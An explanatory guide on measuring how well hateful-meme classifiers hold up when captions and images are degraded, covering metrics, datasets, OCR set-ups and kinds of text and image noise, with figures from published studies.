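# How to test hateful-content classifiers against combined text and image noise

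## What a robustness test of a hateful-content classifier measures

An internet meme is usually a picture with a short text laid over it. Most are jokes, but some attack a group of people. A hateful-content classifier is a program that gives such a post a score, commonly between 0 and 1, with higher scores for posts that are more likely to be hateful. Whoever runs the classifier picks a threshold, say 0.5. Posts that score at or above the threshold count as hateful, and the platform may take them down or send them to a human reviewer, while the rest stay up.

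The score has to draw on both the words and the picture, because each can be harmless alone. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the sentence "love the way you smell today", which is friendly over a photograph of roses and insulting over a photograph of a skunk.

A robustness test measures how reliable a classifier's decisions remain when the text or images in posts are degraded. People misspell words, and phones and websites shrink and recompress pictures. Most of these changes don't stop a person from understanding a post, but they may cause a classifier to misjudge it.

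A hateful-content classifier can miss a hateful post (a false negative) or flag a harmless one (a false positive). A missed post reaches the group it attacks, while a false flag silences whoever posted it, sometimes a member of that same group. *MemeCLIP* (Shah, Shiwakoti and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier attempts to suppress hate against LGBTQ+ people ended up suppressing LGBTQ+ content in general. One type of error can be more common than the other. In the contest described in *SemEval-2022 Task 5* (Fersini, Gasparini and colleagues, 2022), 65 teams tried to detect misogynous memes. Of the 500 misogynous memes in the test, 46 were misclassified by at least half of the teams, compared with 220 of the 500 harmless ones. Many of the harmless memes that nearly every team got wrong contained stock words of misogynous memes, such as "kitchen" and "dishwasher".

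Both errors matter more as platforms hand moderation from people to software. In March 2026, Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems for content enforcement and rely less on outside vendors, once the systems consistently outperformed its current methods. The announcement gave early results for scams, impersonation, account theft and sexual solicitation, but not for hate speech. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models had replaced about half of all human moderation requests in 2025, and that Meta planned to exceed 90% for some types of content.

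In November 2026 the Guardian published Meta employees' complaints about the change. According to Harrison Dupré's summary in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026), they say that the AI systems misjudge nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts that should stay up, and that users find it harder than before to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more actual violations, that people can appeal, and that claims of politically slanted enforcement are baseless. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that these figures come from internal tests that nobody has independently checked, and that Meta has not published what it counted as a mistake. Even if the figures are right, an average over all posts does not measure how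 well the systems handle a misspelt caption on a blurred picture. Newer models have not necessarily solved this problem, since Vergani (2026), in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, concludes from a review of 56 studies that better models do not automatically give reliable detection.

### Accuracy, macro-F1 and AUROC

In this invented example, a tester runs a classifier on 1,000 memes. Human annotators have marked 200 of them as hateful and 800 as harmless.

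| | Flagged as hateful | Left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Harmless | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

This is a confusion matrix. Accuracy is the share of correct decisions, here (120 + 760) / 1,000, or 88%. That is only 8 percentage points above the 80% that a program would reach on the same memes by flagging nothing.

The F1 score is calculated separately for each class. For the hateful class, precision is the share of flagged memes that are hateful, 120/160 = 0.75, and recall is the share of hateful memes that the classifier flagged, 120/200 = 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.667. For the harmless class, precision is 760/840 and recall is 760/800, which gives an F1 of 0.927. Macro-F1, which Fersini and colleagues used to rank their teams, is the unweighted average of the two class scores, here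 0.797. Because the small class counts as much as the large one, the program that flags nothing scores only 0.444.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is calculated from the classifier's scores, not only its decisions. The curve plots the share of hateful memes caught against the share of harmless memes wrongly flagged as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The matrix above gives one point on that curve (60% caught, 5% wrongly flagged). AUROC also equals the probability that a randomly picked hateful meme scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one, with ties counting as half. The example has 200 × 800 = 160,000 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.85 would mean that the classifier puts the equivalent of 136,000 of them in the right order. Random scores give 0.5. Kiela and colleagues recommend AUROC as the main metric, with accuracy beside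 it because accuracy is easier to interpret on a balanced test set. More recent work, such as *DARC-CLIP* (2026), reports accuracy, macro-F1 and AUROC.

A robustness test has good reason to do the same, since noise can lower one metric without changing another. If noise lowers every score in the example by the same amount, the memes stay in the same order and AUROC does not change. But with the threshold fixed, the classifier might now catch 80 hateful memes instead of 120, and wrongly flag 20 harmless ones instead of 40. Macro-F1 would then fall from 0.797 to 0.725. Accuracy would fall only from 88% to 86%, even though the number of missed hateful memes would rise by half, from 80 to 120.

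In *Rainbow Noise*, Tong, Wei and colleagues (2025) added typing errors to the captions of memes on LGBTQ+ subjects and tested MemeBLIP2, a classifier trained on such memes. Accuracy fell from 0.768 to 0.724, but AUROC fell only from 0.808 to 0.804. The classifier still ranked the memes almost as well, so the most likely cause of the lower accuracy is a threshold that no longer suited the scores.

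AUROC is also less informative for a system that answers only yes or no. Without graded scores to rank, it equals the average of the recall rates for the two classes, which on a balanced test set is the same as accuracy. Tong and colleagues report that GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, has an accuracy of 0.738 and an AUROC of 0.735 on clean inputs, and the two figures stay within 0.003 of each other under every kind of single-channel noise. One would expect this pattern if GPT-4.1 gave only yes-or-no answers. If it did, comparing its AUROC of 0.735 with the 0.834 of MemeCLIP, a specialised classifier that produces graded scores, would be unfair to GPT-4.1.

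### Perturbations, baselines and cells

A perturbation is a change to an input that should leave the correct label unchanged. For example, swapping two letters in a caption is a perturbation, but deleting the word "not" usually isn't. Perturbations that work by the same mechanism, such as typing errors or image compression, form a family. Each perturbation has a severity, which is its level on an ordered scale of strength.

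The clean baseline is the system's score on the same items without perturbation. Every loss is a difference from this score, so each system and metric needs a single baseline. Tong and colleagues, however, list MemeBLIP2's clean accuracy as 0.757 beside their image results and 0.768 beside their text results. This gap of 1.1 points is more than half the largest loss that image noise alone caused in that model, which was 1.9 points.

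A cell is one combination of a text condition and an image condition, such as typing errors in the caption with a blurred picture. Tong and colleagues used four kinds of text noise and three kinds of image noise, which make twelve combined cells. Adding a "no noise" condition on each side gives 5 × 4 = 20 cells. These are the twelve combinations, seven cells in which only the text or only the image is noisy, and the clean baseline.

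### Clean accuracy, average loss and worst-case loss

People who say a classifier "works" or "is robust" may mean any of three things, and good results on one are weak evidence of good results on the others.

Most published comparisons report clean accuracy, which is how often a classifier is right on data without added noise. Adding noise can change how the classifiers rank. In the text experiments of Tong and colleagues, MemeBLIP2 scored 0.768 on clean captions and MemeCLIP scored 0.743. After the researchers paraphrased every caption by translating it into another language and back into English, MemeCLIP stayed at 0.743 and MemeBLIP2 dropped to 0.719.

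Average loss under ordinary noise is the expected drop in the classifier's performance when changes come from everyday causes unrelated to the classifier, such as typos or a website compressing uploads. The tester chooses the noise in advance, applies it to every item and averages the results.

Worst-case loss is relevant when somebody is trying to beat the classifier. An optimised attack uses information about the classifier to search the changes that the test permits for one that produces a wrong decision. A meme then counts as correctly handled only if the classifier gets it right under every permitted change. Worst-case loss and average loss can differ widely. Suppose each of the 1,000 memes in the earlier example has ten noisy versions. Of the 880 memes that the classifier got right when clean, 580 stay right in all ten versions and 300 go wrong in exactly one. The other 120 memes, which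 were wrong when clean, stay wrong in every version. Average accuracy over the noisy versions is 85%, a loss of 3 percentage points, while worst-case accuracy is 58%, a loss of 30 points.

Worst-case loss is also much harder to establish than average loss. Estimates of the average become more stable as the sample grows, but when an attack fails, a better search might still have found one that worked. Tong and colleagues included a single optimised pattern, applied to every image, as a strong worst-case test. MemeCLIP's accuracy rose slightly under it, from 0.744 to 0.753, whereas ordinary corruptions such as blur and digital artefacts lowered it to 0.724. This suggests that the pattern was a weak attack on this particular model, and that the model's true worst case is still unknown.

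Their grid mixes ordinary noise with noise produced by optimisation. Typing errors and back-translation are ordinary, as are the standard image corruptions and random blends of simple image edits. The other two text families and the fixed image pattern are optimised. Only four of the twelve combined cells are therefore ordinary in both text and image. An average over all twelve would describe neither what happens to everyday posts nor what a determined opponent could do, so a tester who wants to know either has to keep the two groups of cells separate.

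### Four datasets

Most of the evidence on noisy memes comes from a few public datasets. Hateful Memes is from the paper by Kiela and colleagues, PrideMM is from the paper by Shah and colleagues, and MAMI is the dataset from the misogyny contest. *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets* (Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced HarMeme. In the table, OCR stands for optical character recognition, software that reads text in images.

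| Dataset | Memes | Source | Main label | How the words are supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 10,000 | Memes from public social media groups, rebuilt on Getty stock images | Hateful or not | Text recorded by the tool that built the meme |
| PrideMM | 5,063 | Facebook, Twitter and Reddit, 2020–2024 | Hateful or not | Google OCR, then cleaned |
| MAMI | 10,000 for training, 1,000 for testing | Twitter, Reddit and meme websites | Misogynous or not | Google OCR |
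| HarMeme | 3,544 | Google Image Search and public Instagram groups, on COVID-19 | Very harmful, partially harmful or harmless | Google OCR |

Kiela and colleagues define hate speech as a direct or indirect attack on people because of characteristics such as race, religion, sex or disability. They built Hateful Memes to defeat classifiers that use only the text or only the image, partly by adding harmless near-copies of hateful memes. Trained annotators reached 84.7% accuracy on the test set, compared with 69.5% for the best baseline model. Lippe, Holla and colleagues (2020), in *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes*, count 12,140 memes including the additional sets from the accompanying competition, so two studies "on Hateful Memes" may have used different items. Kiela and colleagues also filtered out content with slurs, because a slur is hateful without any picture.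 Typing errors in this dataset therefore fall mostly on everyday words, and the results provide little evidence about misspelt slurs.

PrideMM is almost evenly split, with 2,482 hateful images and 2,581 others, and it includes posters and infographics as well as memes. MAMI's test set is exactly balanced, but its labels are less reliable. Fersini and colleagues report annotator agreement of 0.58 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Shah and colleagues report 0.74 for PrideMM's hate label in their final annotation phase. When a classifier changes its decision on a meme that annotators disagreed about, the change isn't clearly an error.

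HarMeme's "harmful" labels cover more than hate. One meme labelled harmful likens American news channels to China's censors, which may damage the channels without attacking anybody for who they are. *MOMENTA* (2021) counts 213 very harmful, 1,036 partially harmful and 2,295 harmless memes in HarMeme, and adds a sister set of 3,552 memes about US politics. Because the top class is so small, researchers can merge the two harmful levels, as *Read as You See* (2025) does for the sister set. Merging them in HarMeme gives 1,249 harmful memes, about 35% of the total, so a classifier that flags nothing would score 65% accuracy.

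The items in these collections vary in how clean they are even before a tester adds noise. Pramanick and colleagues rejected memes with blurry or incomplete text, so a blur test on HarMeme starts from pictures more legible than those on a real platform. In PrideMM, Shah and colleagues stripped symbols, links and non-English characters from the OCR output and warn that some accidental errors remain. All four datasets supply the words as text alongside the picture, but only Hateful Memes records the text that annotators placed on the image. In the other three, the captions may already contain misreadings.

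## How a classifier receives the words in a meme

A meme usually reaches a platform as a single image file, with the words drawn into its pixels. The public datasets also supply the words as separate text, so a researcher can use that text instead of extracting the words from the image. This choice determines what "text noise" and "image noise" mean in a test, and can change which of the two appears to harm the classifier's performance more.

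### Transcript, OCR and image-only input

With transcript input, the classifier receives the picture and a text file of the meme's words. The picture normally still has the words on it. A text encoder turns the words into numbers, an image encoder does the same for the picture, and the classifier combines the two into a score. Researchers also use this set-up with general-purpose models. The prompt in *From Shallow Humor to Metaphor* (2025) has one slot for the meme and another for its "textual element", and the tests on HarMeme in *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) supply both the image and its text.

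With OCR input, the system starts with only the picture. OCR software finds and recognises the characters in it, then passes the text to the classifier together with the picture. Some systems clean up the text first. In *MemeTrace* (2026), a system for tracing where memes come from, the EasyOCR library reads the image, and GPT-4o removes watermarks and corrects errors. Cleanup like this might also correct a typing error that a tester added on purpose, so that the classifier never receives it.

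A classifier that receives only the image has to read the words itself. Some multimodal language models do this well. Van and Wu (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models*, tested GPT-4o on 2,000 items from Hateful Memes. Its accuracy was 76.85% with the image alone and 72.85% with OCR text added. Gemini Pro Vision's accuracy rose slightly with the added text, from 70.70% to 71.40%.

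"Noise in the text only" means something different in each set-up. With a transcript, the tester edits only the text file, so a misspelt caption accompanies an image that still shows the correct words. A user who misspells a word while making a meme doesn't create this mismatch, and a model that can read text in images may recover the correct word from the picture. With OCR input, the tester can draw the error into the picture before the software reads it, or edit the software's output, which creates the same mismatch. With image-only input, there is no text file, so the tester has to redraw the letters or degrade only the part of the picture that contains them.

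### One meme under the same noise

In an invented example, a photograph of a sleepy cat has the words "monday morning face" on it. A typing error swaps two letters to give "mornign". A blur covers the whole picture and makes the OCR software read "rn" as "m".

| Noise | Transcript input | OCR input | Image-only input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error | Text: "monday mornign face". Sharp picture showing "morning" | Text: "monday mornign face". Sharp picture, redrawn to show "mornign" | Sharp picture, redrawn to show "mornign" |
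| Blur | Text: "monday morning face". Blurred picture | Text: "monday moming face". Blurred picture | Blurred picture showing "morning" |
| Both | Text: "monday mornign face". Blurred picture showing "morning" | Text: "monday momign face". Blurred picture showing "mornign" | Blurred picture showing "mornign" |

If the classifier receives a transcript, its text input stays perfect under any amount of blur, even when the words in the picture are unreadable. The test therefore underestimates how much blur would harm a system that has to read those words from the image. If the classifier receives OCR output, blurring the picture also introduces spelling mistakes into the text, so a test cell meant to have noise only in the picture has noise in both channels. If the classifier receives only the image, it may have made a wrong decision under blur because it no longer recognised what was pictured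 or because it could no longer read the caption, and the score alone doesn't show which.

### How often OCR software misreads memes

OCR software makes mistakes on memes even before a tester adds noise. These are usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of words wrongly replaced, left out or added, divided by the number of words in the correct text. *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning* (Breiteneder, Masoudian and colleagues, 2026) reports word error rates of 0.52 for PaddleOCR, 0.55 for EasyOCR and 0.81 for Tesseract on test memes about COVID-19 and US politics from HarMeme and its sister set. HarMeme's transcripts come from Google's OCR, so if the researchers used them as the correct text, some of the errors counted may be mistakes in the transcripts.

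They also measured how such errors affect a classifier. MOMENTA, a harmful-meme classifier, scored an F1 of 52.1 out of 100 on the three-level version of the COVID-19 memes with the dataset's text, and 40.8 with text from PaddleOCR. It scored 43.6 when they removed the text from 30% of the memes and 37.6 when they removed it from half. Bad OCR therefore lowered the score about as much as removing the text from 40% of the memes would. The score of a model they designed to cope with missing text fell only from 54.2 to 50.0.

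Earlier results in *Memes in the Wild* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) are consistent with this. The paper tested models trained on Hateful Memes, replacing the recorded captions with text that Tesseract OCR extracted from the images. F1 fell from 0.408 to 0.320 for a text-only model and from 0.499 to 0.471 for the best of three models that combined a text encoder with an image encoder. The second drop was presumably smaller because the images were unchanged. The combined model scored only 0.377 on memes from Pinterest, but OCR can't explain all of that drop, since the memes were different and their labels came from search keywords.

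The number of OCR errors is a poor guide to the harm they do. In *Beyond OCR Accuracy* (2026), two OCR systems supplied text for answering questions about degraded images. The system with the lower character error rate (0.42 compared with 0.46) led to fewer correct answers (42.8% compared with 57.5%), because losing one key word did more harm than many small misspellings. Something similar probably holds for hate speech. *BanglaMemeX* (2026) notes that a small change in spelling, negation or slang can alter whether a Bangla meme reads as hateful. Its memes were transcribed by hand because every model tried was weak at reading them automatically.

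Different OCR programs are also sensitive to different kinds of image noise. On scanned clinical reports, *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives* (2025) found that Tesseract's errors rose with blur and uneven lighting, while docTR's rose with rotation. If the same is true of memes, a blur test of a classifier that uses Tesseract will partly measure Tesseract's errors. Automatically correcting the extracted text doesn't reliably help. *RoMemes* (2024), which presents a collection of Romanian memes, found that the OCR errors were mostly misread letters and stray lines of random characters, and that a grammar-correction model made the text less accurate.

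*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares all three set-ups on 1,500 general questions, most of them multiple-choice. No study here compares all three on hateful memes. Liu, Feng and colleagues gave each question to a model as text, as a picture of the text, and as text that OCR software read from that picture. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two open models.

| How the question arrived | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
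|---|---|---|
| As text | 59.1 | 59.3 |
| As a picture, read by the model itself | 52.3 | 50.2 |
| Through Tesseract | 33.2 | 35.4 |
| Through PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 56.0 | 56.9 |

A good OCR program did better than the model's own reading, and a poor one did far worse. Switching from text to pictures also affected leading models differently, lowering Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 1.6 points and GPT-5.2's by 11.7 points. A tester therefore can't assume that results from one set-up carry over to another, even for a recent model.

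### HateProof

The most detailed test with OCR input is *HateProof* (Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues, 2023), which trained three classifiers on clean memes from MAMI, Hateful Memes and HarMeme, then tested them on noisy ones. Two of the classifiers, UNITER and VisualBERT, process words and image regions together in one network. The third processes the text with a language model (RoBERTa) and the picture with an image network (ResNet), then combines the results. Google's OCR software read the words again from each noisy image.

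All nine noise conditions changed the picture file. Three targeted the text: one added a positive word in small print, another blurred the caption, and the third scattered black and white pixels ("salt and pepper") over the caption area. Five affected the whole picture: two used salt and pepper at different strengths, two used different strengths of "spread", which swaps pixels at random to make the image jittery, and one added a dot pattern like newspaper print. The ninth combined the added word with salt and pepper over the whole picture.

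On clean memes, macro-F1 was about 85 out of 100 on MAMI, 61 to 64 on Hateful Memes and 74 to 79 on HarMeme. The table shows how much each kind of noise lowered the score, averaged here over the three classifiers. A negative number means the score rose.

| Noise | MAMI | Hateful Memes | HarMeme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added word | 0.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Blurred caption | 1.1 | −0.3 | 8.2 |
| Salt and pepper on caption | 0.7 | −0.8 | 1.1 |
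| Salt and pepper on picture, low | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Salt and pepper on picture, high | 5.0 | 2.9 | 12.3 |
| Newsprint | 10.0 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Spread, low | 1.3 | 1.6 | 13.8 |
| Spread, high | 6.0 | 4.3 | 27.1 |
| Added word with salt and pepper on picture | 9.4 | 2.5 | 5.7 |

The largest loss was 28.2, for VisualBERT on HarMeme under strong spread. The paper's abstract mentions drops as high as 10%, but its results include much larger ones. Aggarwal and colleagues describe the losses as percentage differences, which could mean percentage points or a share of the clean score. VisualBERT's macro-F1 would have fallen from 75.6 to 47.4 if they meant percentage points, or to 54.3 if they meant a share of the clean score. A tester can avoid this ambiguity by publishing the scores before and after adding noise.

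Averaged over all datasets and classifiers, the five whole-picture noise conditions lowered scores by 6.9 points and the three text conditions by 1.0. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that image noise is always more severe than text noise, but on HarMeme, blurring the caption lowered scores more than the newsprint image noise did. HarMeme's test set has only 354 memes, so differences of a point or two there may be chance.

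Aggarwal and colleagues tried two training methods meant to make classifiers more robust on UNITER, separately and together, and they helped only a little. On HarMeme, the combination recovered an average of 0.85 of the 9.94 points lost to noise, and on MAMI it reduced performance further.

Nobody can split the result of combining the added word with salt-and-pepper noise into a text part and an image part, because the paper doesn't specify the strength of the noise. For UNITER on HarMeme, the added word alone raised the score by 1.5, while salt and pepper alone lowered it by 4.9 at low strength or 16.6 at high strength. Together they lowered it by 6.6. This is more damage than the sum of the two separate effects if the noise was at low strength, but much less if it was at high strength.

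Knowing the strength would not be enough, however, because both changes are in the same picture. The scattered pixels may stop the OCR software from reading the added word, the original caption or both. To separate these effects, the researchers would also have had to test the classifier on the noisy picture with clean text.

### Why results on text and image noise differ

Two years later, Tong and colleagues concluded the opposite, that noisy text does more harm. MemeBLIP2's largest loss of accuracy from noisy captions was more than twice its largest loss from noisy images.

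The input set-up probably explains much of the disagreement. Tong and colleagues supplied the captions as transcripts, so their image noise could not damage the words the text encoder received. In HateProof, every whole-picture condition could damage both the picture and the text. HateProof's text conditions made letters harder to read or added one word, but none misspelt or reworded the caption, and Google's OCR software may still have read it correctly. The paper gives no OCR error rates for the noisy images, so a small performance loss under text noise could mean either that the classifier handled damaged text well or that the text it received was undamaged.

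Breiteneder and colleagues' results make this explanation more plausible. Replacing the supplied text with OCR text while keeping the pictures unchanged lowered MOMENTA's score by 11.3 points, which shows that OCR errors alone can cause large losses.

But the set-up can't be the whole explanation. In HateProof, strong spread lowered scores by 27.1 on HarMeme but only 4.3 on Hateful Memes with the same classifiers and OCR software, so the dataset matters a great deal. Tong and colleagues used a fourth dataset (PrideMM), newer classifiers, and different kinds of text and image noise. The two studies also used different main metrics, accuracy and macro-F1.

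A tester could answer the question for a particular classifier with four runs on the same memes. In this invented example, the image noise is a blur, and OCR software reads each picture before and after it is blurred.

| Picture | Text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Read from the clean picture | 0.78 |
| Blurred | Read from the clean picture | 0.75 |
| Clean | Read from the blurred picture | 0.68 |
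| Blurred | Read from the blurred picture | 0.64 |

The blur lowers the score by 3 points when it affects only the picture, 10 when it affects only the text, and 14 when it affects both, which is 1 point more than the separate drops combined. A transcript test would have found only the 3-point drop. The clean baseline also uses OCR text, because comparing the last row with a perfect transcript would count ordinary OCR errors as blur damage.

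The same method doesn't work for image-only input, because the classifier has no separate text to swap. The nearest substitute is to blur only the lettering in one run and everything except the lettering in another.

### Re-rendering the words

To put a typing error into the picture as well as the text, a tester has to re-render the meme, which means removing the words, changing them and drawing them back. Van and Wu developed the removal step for a different purpose, rewriting hateful memes into harmless ones. Adapted to a robustness test, the process has five steps:

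1. An object detector finds the lines of text and draws a box around each.
2. A segmentation model marks the exact shapes of the letters inside the boxes.
3. An inpainting model, which fills gaps in pictures, paints over the letters with a guess at the background.
4. The tester perturbs the correct caption, for example by turning "morning" into "mornign".
5. A program draws the new caption in the old position, with a similar font, size and colour.

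The second step matters because erasing whole boxes could remove other objects along with the text, as Van and Wu point out. In the cat meme, a box around the caption might include an ear.

The tester then gives the redrawn picture to the classifier. With OCR input, the software reads the error from the picture like any other word. With transcript input, the tester also puts the error in the text file so that the text matches the picture. With image-only input, redrawing the picture is the only way to test a real misspelling.

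Re-rendering takes much more work than editing a text file. Every meme needs a correct caption, and each picture passes through several models that can fail. Strokes of the old letters may remain visible, or the filled-in background may look smeared. A paraphrase may be longer than the original and need smaller letters or another line. Many real posts are also harder to redraw than a photo with a caption. Kirk and colleagues estimated that about 15% of their Pinterest memes consisted only of text and another 7% were screenshots. A person therefore has to check the results before anyone relies on them.

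Drawing the words differently can change a classifier's answer even if the spelling stays the same. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven multimodal models general test questions as pictures. Changing only the font shifted accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, and a handwriting font did the most harm. Most models could handle half the original resolution, but their accuracy fell sharply below that. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking did 3.1 points worse overall on pictures of text than on plain text. The gap grew to 7.7 points with very small letters and 9.2 points with a brush-style font.

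A tester can easily mistake such an effect for damage from typing errors. Suppose a classifier has a macro-F1 of 0.78 on the original memes and 0.70 on re-rendered memes with typing errors. The tester also erases the correct captions and redraws them unchanged, in the same font and position. If the classifier scores 0.73 on those memes, re-rendering accounts for 5 points of the 8-point loss and typing errors account for the other 3.

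Memes redrawn with their text unchanged are therefore the right clean baseline for text noise. The score on the original memes is also worth reporting, because a large gap between the two scores is a sign that the redrawn memes no longer resemble real posts. People building a new dataset can reduce this problem by storing each background picture separately from its caption, so that nobody has to erase the caption later.

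## Choosing the kinds of text and image noise

There are far more kinds of noise than a tester can cross in one grid. *AugLy* (2022), an open-source library, offers over 100 ready-made changes to audio, images, text and video. Crossing ten kinds of text noise with ten kinds of image noise, with "no noise" included on each side, gives 121 cells. A workable rule is to list the ways a meme gets changed between its author and the classifier, then pick one perturbation family for each.

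### From the author to the classifier

| Step | Text families | Image families | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the caption | Typing errors, casing and spacing, abbreviations and slang | None | Accident |
| Editing the picture | None | Colour change, borders | Accident |
| Hiding the message from a filter | Look-alike characters, altered spacing | Occlusion | Deliberate disguise |
| Uploading | None | Compression, resampling | Platform processing |
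| Taking a screenshot or photographing a screen, then reposting | Paraphrase, if the reposter rewords or translates the caption | Cropping, watermarks, blur, sensor noise | Accident |
| Reading the words with OCR | Word loss | None | Platform processing |

"Accident" here covers any side effect of ordinary use, including habits such as slang. Accidents and platform processing affect hateful and harmless posts alike and can fall on any part of a post, while disguise falls on the words or details that would reveal the post as hateful. The same edit can therefore be accidental or deliberate. A missing letter is probably a slip in a random word, but may be deliberate in the one offensive word of a caption. A tester who wants to simulate both needs two conditions that differ in where the errors fall. The tester should report them separately, because the amount of disguise on a platform depends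 on how people react to its moderation.

Picking one family per mechanism also stops a single mechanism from dominating the average. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines a classifier's robustness to ordinary image damage as E[P(f(c(x)) = y)]. P(f(c(x)) = y) is the probability that the classifier f gives the correct label y to a picture x after corruption c, and E is the average over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. A tester who takes a plain average over three kinds of blur and one kind of compression is in effect assuming that blur is three times as common as compression. A platform can estimate better weights by inspecting a sample of its uploads. Without those estimates, weighting each mechanism equally is a reasonable start.

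### Text families

Most language models process text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, rather than letter by letter. A program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, and the model has learned a list of numbers for each one. "Morning" may be a single token, but "mornign" probably isn't in the vocabulary, so the tokeniser splits it into fragments, such as "morn" and "ign", that rarely appeared together in the model's training text.

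| Family | Example for "monday morning face" | Effect on the tokens | What sets the strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | "monday mornign face" | A whole word becomes several fragments | Share of letters or words with an error |
| Casing and spacing | "MONDAY morningface" | Different tokens for the same word, or fragments that cross a word boundary | Share of words or spaces changed |
| Look-alike characters | "m0nday morning face" | Fragments with a digit, symbol or foreign letter among them | Share of words changed, and characters changed per word |
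| Abbreviations and slang | "mon morning face" | A different token, which the model may know from other posts | Share of replaceable words that the tester replaces |
| Word loss | "monday face" | A token disappears and the others stay intact | Share of words removed |
| Back-translation | "face on a Monday morning" | Many tokens change, and so does their order | Choice of the other language, number of round trips |

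Some text changes never reach the model. Many systems convert all text to lower case first, which undoes any change of casing. Testing such a system with random capitals would show no loss in performance, because the model would receive the same text as in the clean test. The tester can check for this by running both the clean and noisy captions through the system's preprocessing and counting how many pairs still differ.

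The choice of noise also depends on whether the classifier receives a transcript or OCR output. A letter from another alphabet may look identical to an ordinary one but have a different character code. With transcript input, the classifier receives that unfamiliar code. If the tester draws the letter into the picture instead, OCR software will often output the ordinary letter because the two look the same. Deleting words mainly simulates OCR mistakes, so it is useful with transcript input. With OCR input, the software already loses words, and deleting more would count the same kind of error twice.

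Back-translation has no natural scale of strength, since one intermediate language isn't "more" noise than another. It also changes more than the wording. In an example from Tong and colleagues, "I am unsure of what it means" becomes "I am not sure what it means", which is a fair paraphrase, but the original's lower-case "i" also becomes a capital and "are human rights" loses its verb. A drop in performance under back-translation may therefore come partly from changed casing or missing words.

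### Six kinds of text noise on 3,000 tweets

In *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA*, Abusaqer and Saquer (2026) compared several families of text noise at three strengths each. They tested two classifiers, a standard RoBERTa language model and RoBERTa-OTA, on 3,000 tweets. RoBERTa-OTA adds a small hand-built table of facts about the groups that hate speech targets. The standard model classified 97.5% of the clean tweets correctly, and the accompanying table shows its accuracy under noise.

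| Perturbation | Strengths | Weakest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting characters | 5%, 10%, 15% | 92.5 | 85.5 | 76.7 |
| Substituting characters | 5%, 10%, 15% | 92.2 | 86.3 | 79.3 |
| Inserting characters | 5%, 10%, 15% | 93.4 | 87.9 | 81.3 |
| Deleting words | 10%, 20%, 30% | 94.2 | 91.2 | 87.0 |
| Abbreviations | 10%, 20%, 30% | 97.1 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| Slang | 10%, 20%, 30% | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |

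Character noise was the most damaging, including for RoBERTa-OTA. At the strongest noise level, deleting characters lowered its score by 19.3 points, compared with 20.8 for the standard model.

But character noise ranks as the most damaging family partly because its level is a percentage of letters, and a small percentage of letters affects a large share of words. Suppose that a 10% level gives every letter a one-in-ten chance of deletion. A five-letter word then has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of staying intact, so about 41% of such words lose at least one letter. At the 5% level, about 23% do. Damaging about 23% of the words this way lowered the score by 5.0 points, while deleting 20% of the words outright lowered it by 6.3. Per affected word, character deletion was therefore no worse than word deletion.

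The slang results are probably not evidence of robustness. The standard model's accuracy was 97.50% on clean tweets and 97.53% at every level of slang, a difference of one tweet in 3,000. Scores with abbreviations were identical at 20% and 30%. The lists of replacements probably contained few words that occur in these tweets, so raising the level changed nothing. Abusaqer and Saquer describe both models as remarkably stable under such variation, but to support that claim they would have to report how many tweets the substitution altered.

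Abusaqer and Saquer removed the harmless tweets, and the classifiers sorted the rest by target (age, ethnicity, gender, religion or other). A wrong answer therefore meant the wrong target group, so the test doesn't show whether noise makes classifiers miss hateful posts. The clean accuracy of 97.5% is also higher than the 95.0% that the same type of model reached in cross-validation, where each tweet is scored by a model that did not train on it. The models may have already seen some of the 3,000 tweets in training, in which case the losses on new tweets could be different.

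### Spelling tests and misspellings written by people

Testers can take some of their text noise from *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020). It contains 3,728 short English sentences in 29 groups, and each group tests one ability of a hate-speech classifier. The researchers chose the groups after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Five groups test spelling changes: swapped letters, missing letters, missing spaces, added spaces, and digits or symbols in place of letters.

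The test covered four systems. Perspective, a commercial tool from Google Jigsaw, caught 89.5% of all the hateful sentences but between 68.2% and 88.7% in the five spelling groups. A BERT language model trained on hateful tweets caught 75.5% overall and between 43.9% and 69.9% in the spelling groups. The published scores don't compare each misspelt sentence with its correctly spelt version, so these gaps can't be treated as losses in a perturbation grid. SiftNinja, another commercial tool, caught only 9.0% of all hateful sentences but 22.5% of those with added spaces. Extra spaces are unlikely to have made hate easier to recognise, so the sentences in that group probably differed in other ways.

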